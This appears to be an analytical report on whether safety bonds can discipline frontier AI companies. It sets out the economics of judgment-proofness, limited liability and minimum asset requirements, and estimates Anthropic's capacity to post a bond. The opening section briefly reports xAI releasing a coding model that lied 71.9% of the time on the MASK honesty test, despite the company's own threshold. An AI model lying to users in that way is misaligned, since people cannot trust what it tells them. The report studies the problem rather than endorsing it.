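# Judgment-proofness and limited liability as limits on safety bonds for frontier AI companies

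## What a safety bond does and where limited liability stops it

A safety bond is money or property that an AI company sets aside in advance and forfeits if it breaks a stated safety commitment or causes a stated harm. The model comes from older industries. United States regulators require bonds or similar security from operators of coal mines, landfills, oil wells and ships with hazardous cargo, so that money for the clean-up exists even if the operator goes bankrupt or walks away. A bond on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies train) would make breaking a safety promise cost the company money. But the amount a company can stake may not be enough, because the harms people fear would cost more than the company is worth.

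Most of the promises are conditional. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key part of companies' safety frameworks is "if-then commitments", under which a company adds safeguards or stops if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Few of these are firm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on whether they had a policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short. Four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Even a precise promise may not hold. Elon Musk's company xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply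 to coding models. xAI had staked nothing on the rule. With a bond in place, somebody outside the company would have had to decide whether the exemption was real, and xAI could have lost money as a result.

### How a bond differs from other ways of paying

In coal mining, for example, a company posts a bond payable to the regulator before it gets a permit. The regulator is a state agency if the state has its own approved programme, and otherwise the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE). The regulator sets the bond at what it would cost a third party to restore the land if the company did not. OSMRE's *Reclamation Bonds* describes how the regulator then releases the money in stages, as the company regrades the site, replants it and shows that the plants are established.

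The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983) allows several forms of bond. For a collateral bond, the company deposits cash or securities with the regulator, or pledges land or a bank's letter of credit. For a surety bond, a licensed surety company promises to pay. Mining companies that pass tests such as a tangible net worth of at least $10 million can also use a "self-bond", which is their own legally binding promise with no collateral behind it. A self-bond hardly counts as a bond under the definition used here, because the company has not handed over any assets.

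That last point, together with who pays and when, separates a bond from its neighbours.

| Arrangement | When payment falls due | Who finally bears the cost | Is the money already out of the company's hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bond | On the breach or harm that the bond names | The company | Yes |
| Fine | After an authority establishes a violation | The company | No |
| Damages | After harm, and a judgment or settlement | The company, as far as its assets go | No |
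| Insurance | After a loss that the policy covers | The insurer, in return for premiums | Only the premiums |
| Guarantee | When the company fails to pay | The guarantor, unless it recovers the sum from the company | No |
| Catastrophe bond | When a defined disaster occurs | Outside investors | The investors' money is; the company pays them a yield |

Despite its name, the catastrophe bond is the instrument least like a safety bond, which is meant to leave the loss with the developer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds to pass extreme losses to investors.

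Insurance is harder to distinguish from a bond, since insurance companies often sell surety bonds. The economist James Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, separates the two by the kind of cost they cover. A landfill operator knows that it will one day have to cap, replant and monitor the site, and a bond usually secures that work. Insurance usually covers harm that may never happen, such as the landfill contaminating groundwater. A surety typically pays only if the operator defaults, and then has a claim against the operator, so it charges mainly for the risk of bankruptcy. An insurer pays whether or not the client is solvent, so it has to price the hazard itself. AI companies face both kinds of cost. Running an evaluation before release, or withholding a model that fails it, is like capping the landfill, because the duty is known beforehand and an outsider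 can check it. A pandemic that begins with a misused model is an uncertain harm, like groundwater contamination.

A bond also does not cap what the company owes. When forfeited coal bonds have proved too small to restore the land, OSMRE has pursued the operator for the rest, and a federal court in Tennessee upheld its right to do so in 1986. The law can therefore require a bond and still hold the company liable for damages, but AI liability proposals often include only damages. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill's key provisions include private lawsuits and civil penalties, but no bond. Collecting damages or penalties would then depend on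 the developer's ability to pay after causing harm on a scale that, in the summary's words, "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb".

### Limited liability and the judgment-proof company

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages it is or could be liable for. Some lawyers use the term only for defendants who have nothing. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell applies it to any shortfall, so even a very rich company can be judgment-proof in that sense.

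Shavell's example is an injurer with $30,000 in assets who causes an accident and faces a judgment of $100,000. The injurer pays $30,000 and the victims go without the other $70,000. Before an accident, the injurer therefore has no financial reason to treat a possible loss of $100,000, or even $1 million, as worse than one of $30,000. In Shavell's formal model, such parties take up dangerous activities too readily and take too little care when engaged in them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies the point to an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and any harm beyond that level would not add to the developer's financial loss.

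Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. It extends the problem from poor defendants to companies with rich owners. If the $30,000 belongs to a company whose shareholders have $10 million elsewhere, the victims still collect only $30,000. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a shareholder, such as a parent company, liable for the company's wrongs, but that is an exception. Boyd, quoting the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, notes that owners can also liquidate a company and distribute its assets before claims for slow-appearing harm arrive.

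The relevant figure is therefore the company's reachable assets (A), meaning what a claimant could collect after the event has lowered asset values and prior creditors have taken their share. This amount is smaller than the company's wealth on an ordinary day.

A bond that the company funds itself does not raise this ceiling, which would take money from someone else. If the injurer with $30,000 posts $20,000 of it as a bond, the most it can lose is still $30,000. The bond does make payment more certain, because the company can no longer spend the $20,000 or pay it out to shareholders, and the regulator does not have to go through years of appeals to collect it. Boyd notes that some instruments, including letters of credit, give regulators almost instant access to the money, so the polluter then has to show that it was not liable.

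### Deterring a breach and paying for harm

Under the coal regulations, a bonding system must leave the regulator with "sufficient money to complete the reclamation plan" and give the mining company a "substantial economic incentive" to do the work itself. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) calls these the compensating effect and the binding effect, and shows how much the two can differ.

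Raub starts from a game in which one player decides whether to trust a second, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. The second player gains more from abuse. The first player foresees this and withholds trust, so both end up worse off than if trust had been given and honoured. Now suppose the second player first posts a "hostage", something of value that they lose if they abuse the trust. If the hostage is worth more to them than the extra gain from abuse, honouring the trust becomes the better choice, and the first player can safely trust them. The hostage need not be worth anything to the person who holds it. Raub illustrates this with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper has lost her nerve and would free her prisoner if she could be sure of his silence. The prisoner can confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, which gives him a reason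 to stay silent even though the confession would not compensate her if he talked.

Harm, H, is the loss to everyone outside the AI company if things go wrong. The gain from breach, G, is what the company expects to earn or save by breaking its commitment. The forfeited sum, F, is what it loses if the bond is taken, and the chance of forfeiture, p, is the probability that a breach is discovered and the bond is taken. To pay for the harm in full, the bond must be at least as large as H. To deter a breach, the company's expected loss, p times F, must exceed G. Raub's simplest model assumes that the hostage is always lost after an abuse, so p is 1.

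In the earlier example of a $100,000 accident, suppose that skipping a precaution saves the injurer $5,000 and that a breach carries an even chance of forfeiting a $20,000 bond. The expected loss is $10,000, twice the saving, so an injurer who weighs only money keeps the promise to take the precaution, even though the bond would cover only a fifth of the harm. If the chance of forfeiture falls to one in five, the expected loss drops to $4,000, which is less than the saving, and the same injurer breaks the promise, although neither the harm nor the injurer's wealth has changed.

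Judgment-proofness therefore limits compensation much more than deterrence. But a bond of this kind deters only the breach of a commitment, so it prevents harm only if keeping the commitment would prevent it. Shavell raises the equivalent concern about safety regulation, which works only as well as the authority's ability to devise good rules. A company that follows those rules still does not pay for the risk that remains. Weil considers this a serious weakness in AI, where today's best practices may not make a powerful model safe, and prefers to make developers liable for harm whatever precautions they took. If he is right about some dangers, a bond against them would have to be triggered by the harm itself, and the full gap between A and H would then weaken deterrence as well as compensation.

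### The argument against bonds

The case that bonds are futile for frontier AI can be put in four lines.

1. A penalty deters a company only up to its reachable assets, A.
2. The harm feared from frontier AI, H, exceeds A.
3. The sum that a company can post in advance and forfeit, F, is smaller still.
4. Therefore bonds cannot discipline frontier AI companies.

The opening premise restates Shavell's example, and it holds for a company that cares only about money. To support the claim that H exceeds A, Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion. The pandemic is the more persuasive example because no company could pay for it. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could on paper pay for several Katrinas, though its market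 value is not cash and would probably fall after a disaster it caused. In the extreme case of human extinction, as Weil observes, nobody would be left to sue.

A common complaint in environmental policy is that bonds are too small. A company cannot spend money on chips or engineers while it is tied up in a bond. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, count such liquidity constraints among the main obstacles to bonding, along with moral hazard and legal restrictions. Boyd cites a government study of 40 medium-sized waste companies, 37 of which had estimated obligations larger than their net worth. When the Pennsylvania coal company Glacial Minerals went bankrupt in the early 1990s, it left 28 mine sites that were discharging polluted water, and its bonds paid for treatment at three of them. More recently, *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance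 for End-of-Life Obligations* found that many financial assurance requirements for energy projects were failing across the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Much of this evidence concerns companies far poorer than the leading AI developers, so it is better evidence of how regulators set and enforce bonds than of how much a rich company could post.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion also assumes that the bond must be about as large as the harm, H. That is true for compensation, but deterrence depends on how the bond compares with G, the company's gain from breaking its word. A company whose bond is tiny beside H may still lose more than it gains from a breach. But G may itself be enormous. Friedman thinks it plausible that the first company to market a highly sophisticated general-purpose model would gain a disproportionate share of customers and easier access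 to capital. A bond would have to outweigh whatever part of that advantage a breach could secure.

Weil's remedy also penalizes the company while it can still pay. He would have courts add punitive damages after a "near miss", a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. How well this works depends on how many near misses occur for every uninsurable catastrophe. With 1,000, the damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, Weil expects them to be too weak for the most extreme risks.

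Other proposals try to increase A. Shavell discusses compulsory liability insurance, minimum asset requirements, and liability for parties with some control over the injurer, such as parent companies. Friedman would make the other frontier developers collectively pay whatever the responsible developer could not. Commercial insurance may be scarce, because insurers are pulling back from AI, as the title of CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* indicates. Outside money helps victims directly, but its effect on the company's conduct is less certain, because it depends on whether the outsiders can monitor the company and charge it more or restrain it when it takes risks.

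The remaining option is to stake something other than money, so that deterrence can extend beyond A. Shavell gives the example of criminal liability. A manager whose company has nothing left to lose can still fear prison, though he adds that such punishment is costly for society to impose. The coal rules include a milder penalty, under which a mine whose surety goes bankrupt has at most 90 days to replace the bond before it must stop extracting coal. An AI company could similarly stake its permission to train or deploy models. Losing that permission could wipe out future profits that no claimant could ever have collected, but it would not compensate victims.

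## Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

Economists worked out in the 1980s how a shortage of assets weakens an injurer's reasons to be careful. J. S. Summers, in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), modelled injurers who consider only their expected monetary gains and losses and cannot buy insurance. Shavell added insurance to the model and separated the decision to take up a dangerous activity from the decision about how much care to take while doing it.

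### Care, activity and the missing liability

Let x be what a company spends on care each year and q(x) the chance of a disaster in that year. More care lowers the chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. If the disaster happens, the harm is H. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + q(x)H

This cost is lowest at the level of care x\*, where one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar. In symbols, −q′(x\*)H = 1. Now suppose the law makes the company pay for any harm it causes, but the company has only A to lose. Its own cost is

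x + q(x) · min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two sums. If A is less than H, the company stops spending at the point where −q′(x)A = 1. It reaches that point before x\*, while another dollar of care would still save society more than a dollar. The smaller A is, the sooner it stops.

Suppose an AI company has $250 billion in reachable assets but could cause $2 trillion of harm. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, saves society $2 billion a year in expected harm but saves the company only $0.25 billion. If the measure costs $1 billion a year, the company turns it down, even though the benefit to society is twice the cost.

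How much the company underspends on care depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. If doubling the spending always halved the chance of disaster, this company would spend about 35% of what is best for society, and a disaster would be about 2.8 times as likely as at the best level of spending.

The company also takes up the activity too readily. If the chance of the harm is 1% a year, the expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $2.5 billion. If the activity is worth $10 billion a year and the company keeps all of that, it goes ahead and leaves society an expected $10 billion a year worse off. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

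### Strict liability and negligence

So far the company has been strictly liable, meaning it pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, which Shavell sets at x\*. A company that takes due care then avoids liability, whereas under strict liability more care only makes liability less likely. It therefore has a reason to take due care even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. If doubling the spending halves the risk, as before, an AI company would need only $500 billion in assets to choose x\* under negligence, compared with $2 trillion under strict liability. A company with $250 billion would still find it cheaper to be negligent.

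But under negligence, a company that meets the standard of due care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so even a company that could pay in full may take up the activity too often. The court also has to know what due care is. Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that he doubts even the leading developers know this for advanced AI.

A bond works like a negligence rule if the company forfeits it for breaking a stated commitment, because the company can avoid the loss entirely by keeping the commitment. If the company forfeits the bond whenever harm occurs, it works like strict liability.

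### Insurance, risk aversion and the cost of care

A company with too few assets to pay for a disaster has little reason to insure the shortfall. At a 1% yearly chance of disaster, a fair premium for $2 trillion of cover would be $20 billion a year. Without insurance, the AI company expects to lose $2.5 billion a year. The other $17.5 billion of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims, so a risk-neutral company (one that cares only about expected money) does not buy the policy.

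Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause can also lose money on average by buying a little insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of someone with $10,000 who has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected loss is $1,000. Cover of $1,000 would cost $100, and an accident would still take the remaining $9,900, so the expected loss would rise to $1,090.

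In Shavell's model, a risk-averse injurer, who would pay extra to avoid a gamble, buys no insurance if its assets are below a certain level. Above that level, it buys full cover if the insurer can observe how much care it takes, and partial cover if not. Risk aversion can also increase care directly. An injurer whose assets just equal the harm would presumably take more care than x\*, to avoid losing everything. This reduces the shortfall in care at a company run by a risk-averse owner, but the effect is probably weaker at a large public company, whose shareholders can spread their money over many other firms.

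Shavell also assumes that care is an effort, like driving attentively, which does not use up money. Safety testing does use up money, and a company that pays for it has less left for victims to claim. The economist T. R. Beard showed in 1990 that such an injurer might even take too much care. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, derive the result more simply. The company now minimises

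x + q(x)(A − x)

A dollar spent on care costs the company only 1 − q(x) dollars, because victims would have taken that dollar anyway with probability q(x). If this discount is large enough, the company spends more than x\*.

The discount is tiny for rare disasters. If the chance of disaster, q, is 1%, it is one cent per dollar spent on care. The first-order condition implies that the company overspends only if its assets after paying for care exceed a fraction 1 − q of the harm, which here is 99%. A company with $250 billion facing $2 trillion of harm has at most 12.5%. Beard's result matters for likely accidents and for injurers who can almost pay, but it does little to restore deterrence for AI catastrophes.

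### What a bond from the company's own assets changes

If the AI company moves $50 billion of its $250 billion into a bond, a disaster still costs it $250 billion in total, for the same reason that posting $20,000 did not raise the limit for the injurer with $30,000. For a bond of any size B that is no larger than A or H,

B + min(A − B, H − B) = min(A, H)

A bond against harm does not change how much care a company takes if the company would have kept the same assets anyway, because it stands to lose the same total. Buying the bond from a surety company does not help by itself, since the surety can reclaim what it pays from the AI company. The surety's fee may even slightly reduce care by leaving the AI company with less to lose. Shavell makes this point about insurance premiums. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose in an accident that exceeds the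 cover, and so takes less care. A bond raises the most the company can lose only if it brings in new money, for example because shareholders put in capital that they would otherwise have kept out of reach.

Besides speeding up payment, the bond changes who gets paid first. Without one, victims compete with the company's other creditors for whatever is left, and secured lenders come first. A properly arranged bond sets money aside for the victims and stops the company from spending it in the meantime. This can improve deterrence, because A in the model is what the company has on the day of the disaster, which the company has a good deal of control over.

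### When a company chooses to have little to lose

New York taxi owners used to shield their most valuable asset, the medallion that licensed a cab, from accident victims. A medallion was worth about $275,000, and owners often borrowed so much against theirs that victims could recover little by seizing it. Large fleets also split themselves into companies with two or three medallions each. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, report that a jury awarded $3.2 million to a man whom a cab had left permanently disabled, but he settled for $132,000.

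In one model, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion and will earn $200 from the taxi. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. He can reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% by driving carefully, which he minds as much as losing $18. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, victims can still take the $200 of earnings. Driving carefully then reduces his expected loss by $20, so he does it.

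But the entrepreneur can do better by borrowing another $200 against the earnings and spending it straight away. The lender then has first claim on everything, so the entrepreneur has nothing to lose in an accident and stops being careful. Che and Spier show that a company that could have paid for all the harm may borrow so much in this way that it no longer can pay.

Paying victims before lenders can weaken the entrepreneur's reason to take care, because the lender would then charge about 11% interest to cover the risk of not being repaid. The entrepreneur would have only $167 left to lose. Driving carefully makes that loss 10 percentage points less likely, which is worth about $17 to him, less than the $18 of effort it takes. Che and Spier prefer to repay lenders first, up to the $300 that the business needs, and to pay victims before any further debt. The entrepreneur then gains nothing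 from borrowing more and keeps his reason to drive carefully.

Legal scholars disagree about how far such tactics have undermined liability. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability*, published in 1996, argued that the system for collecting money judgments was beginning to fail as companies found cheaper ways to shield their assets with secured debt and divided ownership. White's 1998 reply, *Corporate judgment proofing*, sums up the thesis with LoPucki's image of a poker game that companies can join without putting "chips in the pot". Che and Spier cite another critic, Steven Schwarcz, who pointed out that a company that sells its future income gets cash in return. Victims can claim that cash if it stays in the company, so the tactic works only if the money then leaves, for instance as dividends, share buybacks or higher salaries.

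A bond stops a company from running down the amount posted, B, so a company that would otherwise have run its assets down to nothing still has at least B to lose. If the company funds the bond itself, the bond raises the minimum it could lose without raising the maximum. This matters more for a company with large debts or generous payouts than for one that keeps its cash.

### Requiring a minimum level of assets

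A government can also require anyone who takes up a dangerous activity to hold a minimum level of assets. Regulators often accept a bond or insurance instead, as Shavell (2002) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements*. The asset requirement keeps out the poorest parties, who would take the least care and have the weakest reasons to avoid the activity. It also keeps out some who would have done more good than harm.

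Shavell proves that the best requirement is always lower than H, the level at which everyone who takes part can pay in full. Suppose the government starts at H and lowers the requirement slightly. The newcomers have almost enough to pay for the harm, so nearly all of them make the right decision about whether to take part. A few join when they should not, but their gains almost match the harm they are likely to cause, so society loses very little. The newcomers who should have been allowed in all along bring a real benefit.

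In one of his examples, everyone has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, whatever care they take, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, while the other third would gain 15 and should take part. People with assets below 50 expect to lose less than 5, so they would all join, whichever gain they stand to make. Among people with assets of 50 or more, only those who gain 15 would join. The best asset requirement is therefore 50, half the harm, and raising it to 100 would only shut out people who should take part.

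A $2 trillion requirement would effectively ban almost every frontier AI developer. Shavell's result suggests that a much smaller requirement could achieve most of the useful screening. He adds that the best requirement is higher if companies can raise more capital, because the rule then excludes fewer of them. In the 2002 paper, he finds such rules worthwhile only if the victims are strangers to the company. Customers who know the risks can refuse to buy from a firm that could not compensate them, but the victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no such choice.

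The result also assumes that care changes how likely a disaster is but not how bad it gets, which may not hold for AI. A developer might instead limit the damage, for example by giving only a few users access to a new model at first. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) studies injurers who can control only the size of the harm. Below a certain level of assets, these injurers take no care, because reducing the harm saves them nothing if the remaining harm would still bankrupt them.

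Suppose a measure costing $1 billion a year would cut the harm from a disaster from $2 trillion to $200 billion, while the yearly chance of disaster stays at 1%. The measure would reduce expected harm by $18 billion a year. A company with $250 billion expects to lose $2.5 billion a year without the measure and $3 billion with it ($1 billion for the measure and $2 billion in expected damages). It therefore refuses the measure, although it could have paid for the smaller disaster in full. Only a company with at least $300 billion would accept.

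In this setting, the best asset requirement can be higher than the harm that a careful company would cause. Kim and Koh find that the government should ban every company below the threshold if careless companies do enough damage. Real AI safety work affects both the chance and the size of a disaster, so neither model is enough to determine the right requirement. We also can't assume that Shavell's result, that the requirement can always be smaller than the harm, applies to AI.

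### Evidence from hazardous industries

If limited assets protect companies from liability, large companies should want to move dangerous work into small ones. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this with a regression on the entry of small firms into the United States economy between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later, when a small company may have closed or paid out its money. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins found a 20% increase in the number of small corporations and attributed it to large companies handing over their risky operations. Ringleb and Wiggins trace the incentive to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

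This evidence is indirect, because a count of new firms does not show who moved which work into them. Later studies have had mixed results. Brooks (2002), cited by Che and Spier, found that greater liability for oil spills led oil companies to bring more of their operations in-house. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states as they adopted strict liability for hazardous waste, and found that it made pollution releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

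A 2001 Texas law provides a more direct test of what happens when companies can no longer use bankruptcy to avoid costs. It required oil and gas drillers to have private cover for environmental costs they could not pay themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to compare small and large drillers before and after the change.

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers broke fewer water-protection rules after the law, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower found that most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. Shavell's model predicts these changes, both in how much care companies take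 and in which companies take part.

Small drillers changed their behaviour even though the bonds were small. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* gives the bond for an operator with one to ten wells as $25,000. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* reports that sealing a single well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so a ten-well operator's bond might not pay to seal even one of them.

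One likely reason is that most drillers had to buy the bond from someone else. The seller based the price on the driller's finances and safety record, so a driller with a bad record paid more even before any accident. A cash deposit would not have had this effect. Sellers of AI bonds would have far less experience than sellers of drilling bonds, and only a few large developers to compare.

The rule also had drawbacks. In 2003 the Texas House Research Organization reported that a bill's supporters complained that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price. It is hard to tell from this complaint whether the market was failing or was correctly turning away bad risks. Bonds also do not stop companies from passing on their obligations. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue wells in the United States are especially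 likely to be transferred to companies with lower revenues. The wells continue to produce similar amounts, but the new owners are less likely to seal them.

### Charging for a near miss

Weil proposes punitive damages after a near miss, so that a company pays for a possible catastrophe before it happens. A court would estimate the harm that the company had risked but for which nobody could have collected damages, and would spread those damages over the smaller accidents that do reach court. In his interview with Filan, Weil imagines an AI system that causes modest harm but had a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity.

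Those risks come to 8,100 expected deaths, counting only the eight billion people now alive. At $10 million per life, the figure Filan gives for American regulators, they amount to $81 billion. If every release of such a system led to one near miss, a company with $250 billion could pay. If only one release in ten did, the company would have to pay ten times as much for each near miss, or $810 billion, and would again be judgment-proof. The limit at A therefore still applies under the proposal, but to an event that should be more frequent than a catastrophe.

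Weil accepts that juries would estimate such risks badly. He thinks this matters little as long as they don't consistently guess too high or too low, because companies respond to the damages they expect on average. The law is a bigger obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages. An $81 billion penalty for a modest accident would conflict with both rules.

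Weil would also raise the damages when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would have reduced the risk of catastrophe too. Otherwise a company might get better at avoiding small accidents without making catastrophe less likely. However, Che and Spier cite work by Boyd and Ingberman showing that punitive damages sometimes make judgment-proof firms less careful. If even a minor accident would bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep the accident minor.

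## How much a frontier company could post

The company with $250 billion in the earlier examples resembles Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion in cash at the end of June, based on its prospectus. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash at that date, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). The listing then raised almost $118 billion before fees, which brings the total to about $249 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent since June.

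### Anthropic's value, proceeds and commitments

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the value reached $2.01 trillion on the first day of trading and ended the day at roughly $1.75 trillion. These figures include shares that staff may receive later through options and restricted stock. At $78 a share, the company was worth $1.4 trillion with those shares and about $1 trillion without them, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*.

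Reports of the proceeds range from $64 billion to $119.5 billion because they describe different stages of the sale. The lower figure is based on the early November terms of 825 million shares at no more than $78 each. When Anthropic (2026) set the final price a week later, it had raised the number of shares to 980 million, worth $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more, which took the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported in its closing announcement that it received $91.6 billion of this and selling shareholders received the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The two sales raised $119.5 billion in all, of which Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees.

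Totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing vary even more. In September the figure was $518 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The public prospectus of October listed many contracts but gave no total, so readers added them up differently. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately mentions up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of data-centre leases. If Forlini's total leaves these out, adding them brings it to roughly Mowshowitz's figure.

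On November 2, Anthropic disclosed commitments totaling $895.4 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, the latest figure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the original total was not firm, because one side could still end the contract or some condition had yet to be met. That leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments. Both totals exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that name no fixed sum.

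For a bond, the timing of Anthropic's compute commitments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Most of the remainder falls due between 2031 and 2045.

### The other developers

OpenAI has much less room to post a bond. It now hopes private investors will value it at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it took in about $10 billion and lost more than that. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives an adjusted figure, which leaves out some expenses. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026) reports that the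 *Financial Times* put the operating loss at $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to burn another $40 billion in 2027. The company has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030 and has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). OpenAI would have to fund a large bond while it is already asking investors to cover its losses.

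Alphabet and Meta both develop frontier models and earn large profits from advertising. In 2024 Alphabet made about $100 billion after tax and Meta about $62 billion. But in October 2026 Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share offering to pay for AI, according to a headline in Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, raised about $75 billion when it listed in June, and ABC News put its market value in November at about $1.95 trillion.

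### Why market value is not money to post

A company's market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. Buyers pay for profits they expect in later years, and Anthropic has yet to earn most of those profits. By late October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, and the offer price valued the company at more than 18 times that amount. The share price also moves quickly. EconoTimes reports that it rose from roughly $82 to above $110 in the week to December 1, around the time that Anthropic joined a large-company index. With about 18 billion shares, that changed the company's market value by about $500 billion, ten times the amount of a $50 billion bond.

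No one could turn the whole value into cash, either. Together, the listing and the private sale were the largest in history, but they covered only about 8% of the shares. To sell the other 92%, Anthropic and its shareholders would need buyers for well over $1 trillion of stock, and trying to sell that much would lower the price.

Anthropic could post cash, but it has promised much of its cash to suppliers. If it paid the next 12 months of computing bills from its $249 billion, it would have about $178 billion left. Revenue will cover part of those bills, but it also has to cover staff and other expenses. The commitments up to 2030 are far larger than the cash, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing. Williams thinks it will manage easily if growth continues but could struggle if demand for its products is close to its peak. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook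 for billions in compute*, attributes this risk to the fact that customers can leave at any time while Anthropic would still owe the bills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

A $50 billion bond would take about a fifth of Anthropic's estimated cash, which looks affordable in late 2026. A $200 billion bond would leave the company with enough cash for less than a year of computing payments, and it would rely on new investors or uninterrupted growth to pay the rest.

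### The largest sums that companies have set aside

The table compares some of the largest assurances on record with Anthropic's value at the offer price.

| Arrangement | Sum | What the company handed over | Share of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF's reserved assets for French nuclear clean-up, early 2020s | Over €30 billion (over $30 billion) | Investments that EDF owns but may use only for this purpose | Over 2% |
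| German nuclear waste fund, 2017 | About €24 billion ($27 billion) | Cash, from several utilities | 1.8% |
| BP's trust for the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, 2010 | $20 billion | Cash in instalments, with American assets pledged in the meantime | 1.3% |
| Texaco's appeal bond in Texas, 1985–87 | Over $13 billion demanded | Nothing, because Texaco could not obtain the bond | 0.9% |
| Philip Morris's appeal bond in Illinois, 2003 | $6.8 billion | A $6 billion promissory note from its parent company and $0.8 billion of cash in instalments | 0.5% |

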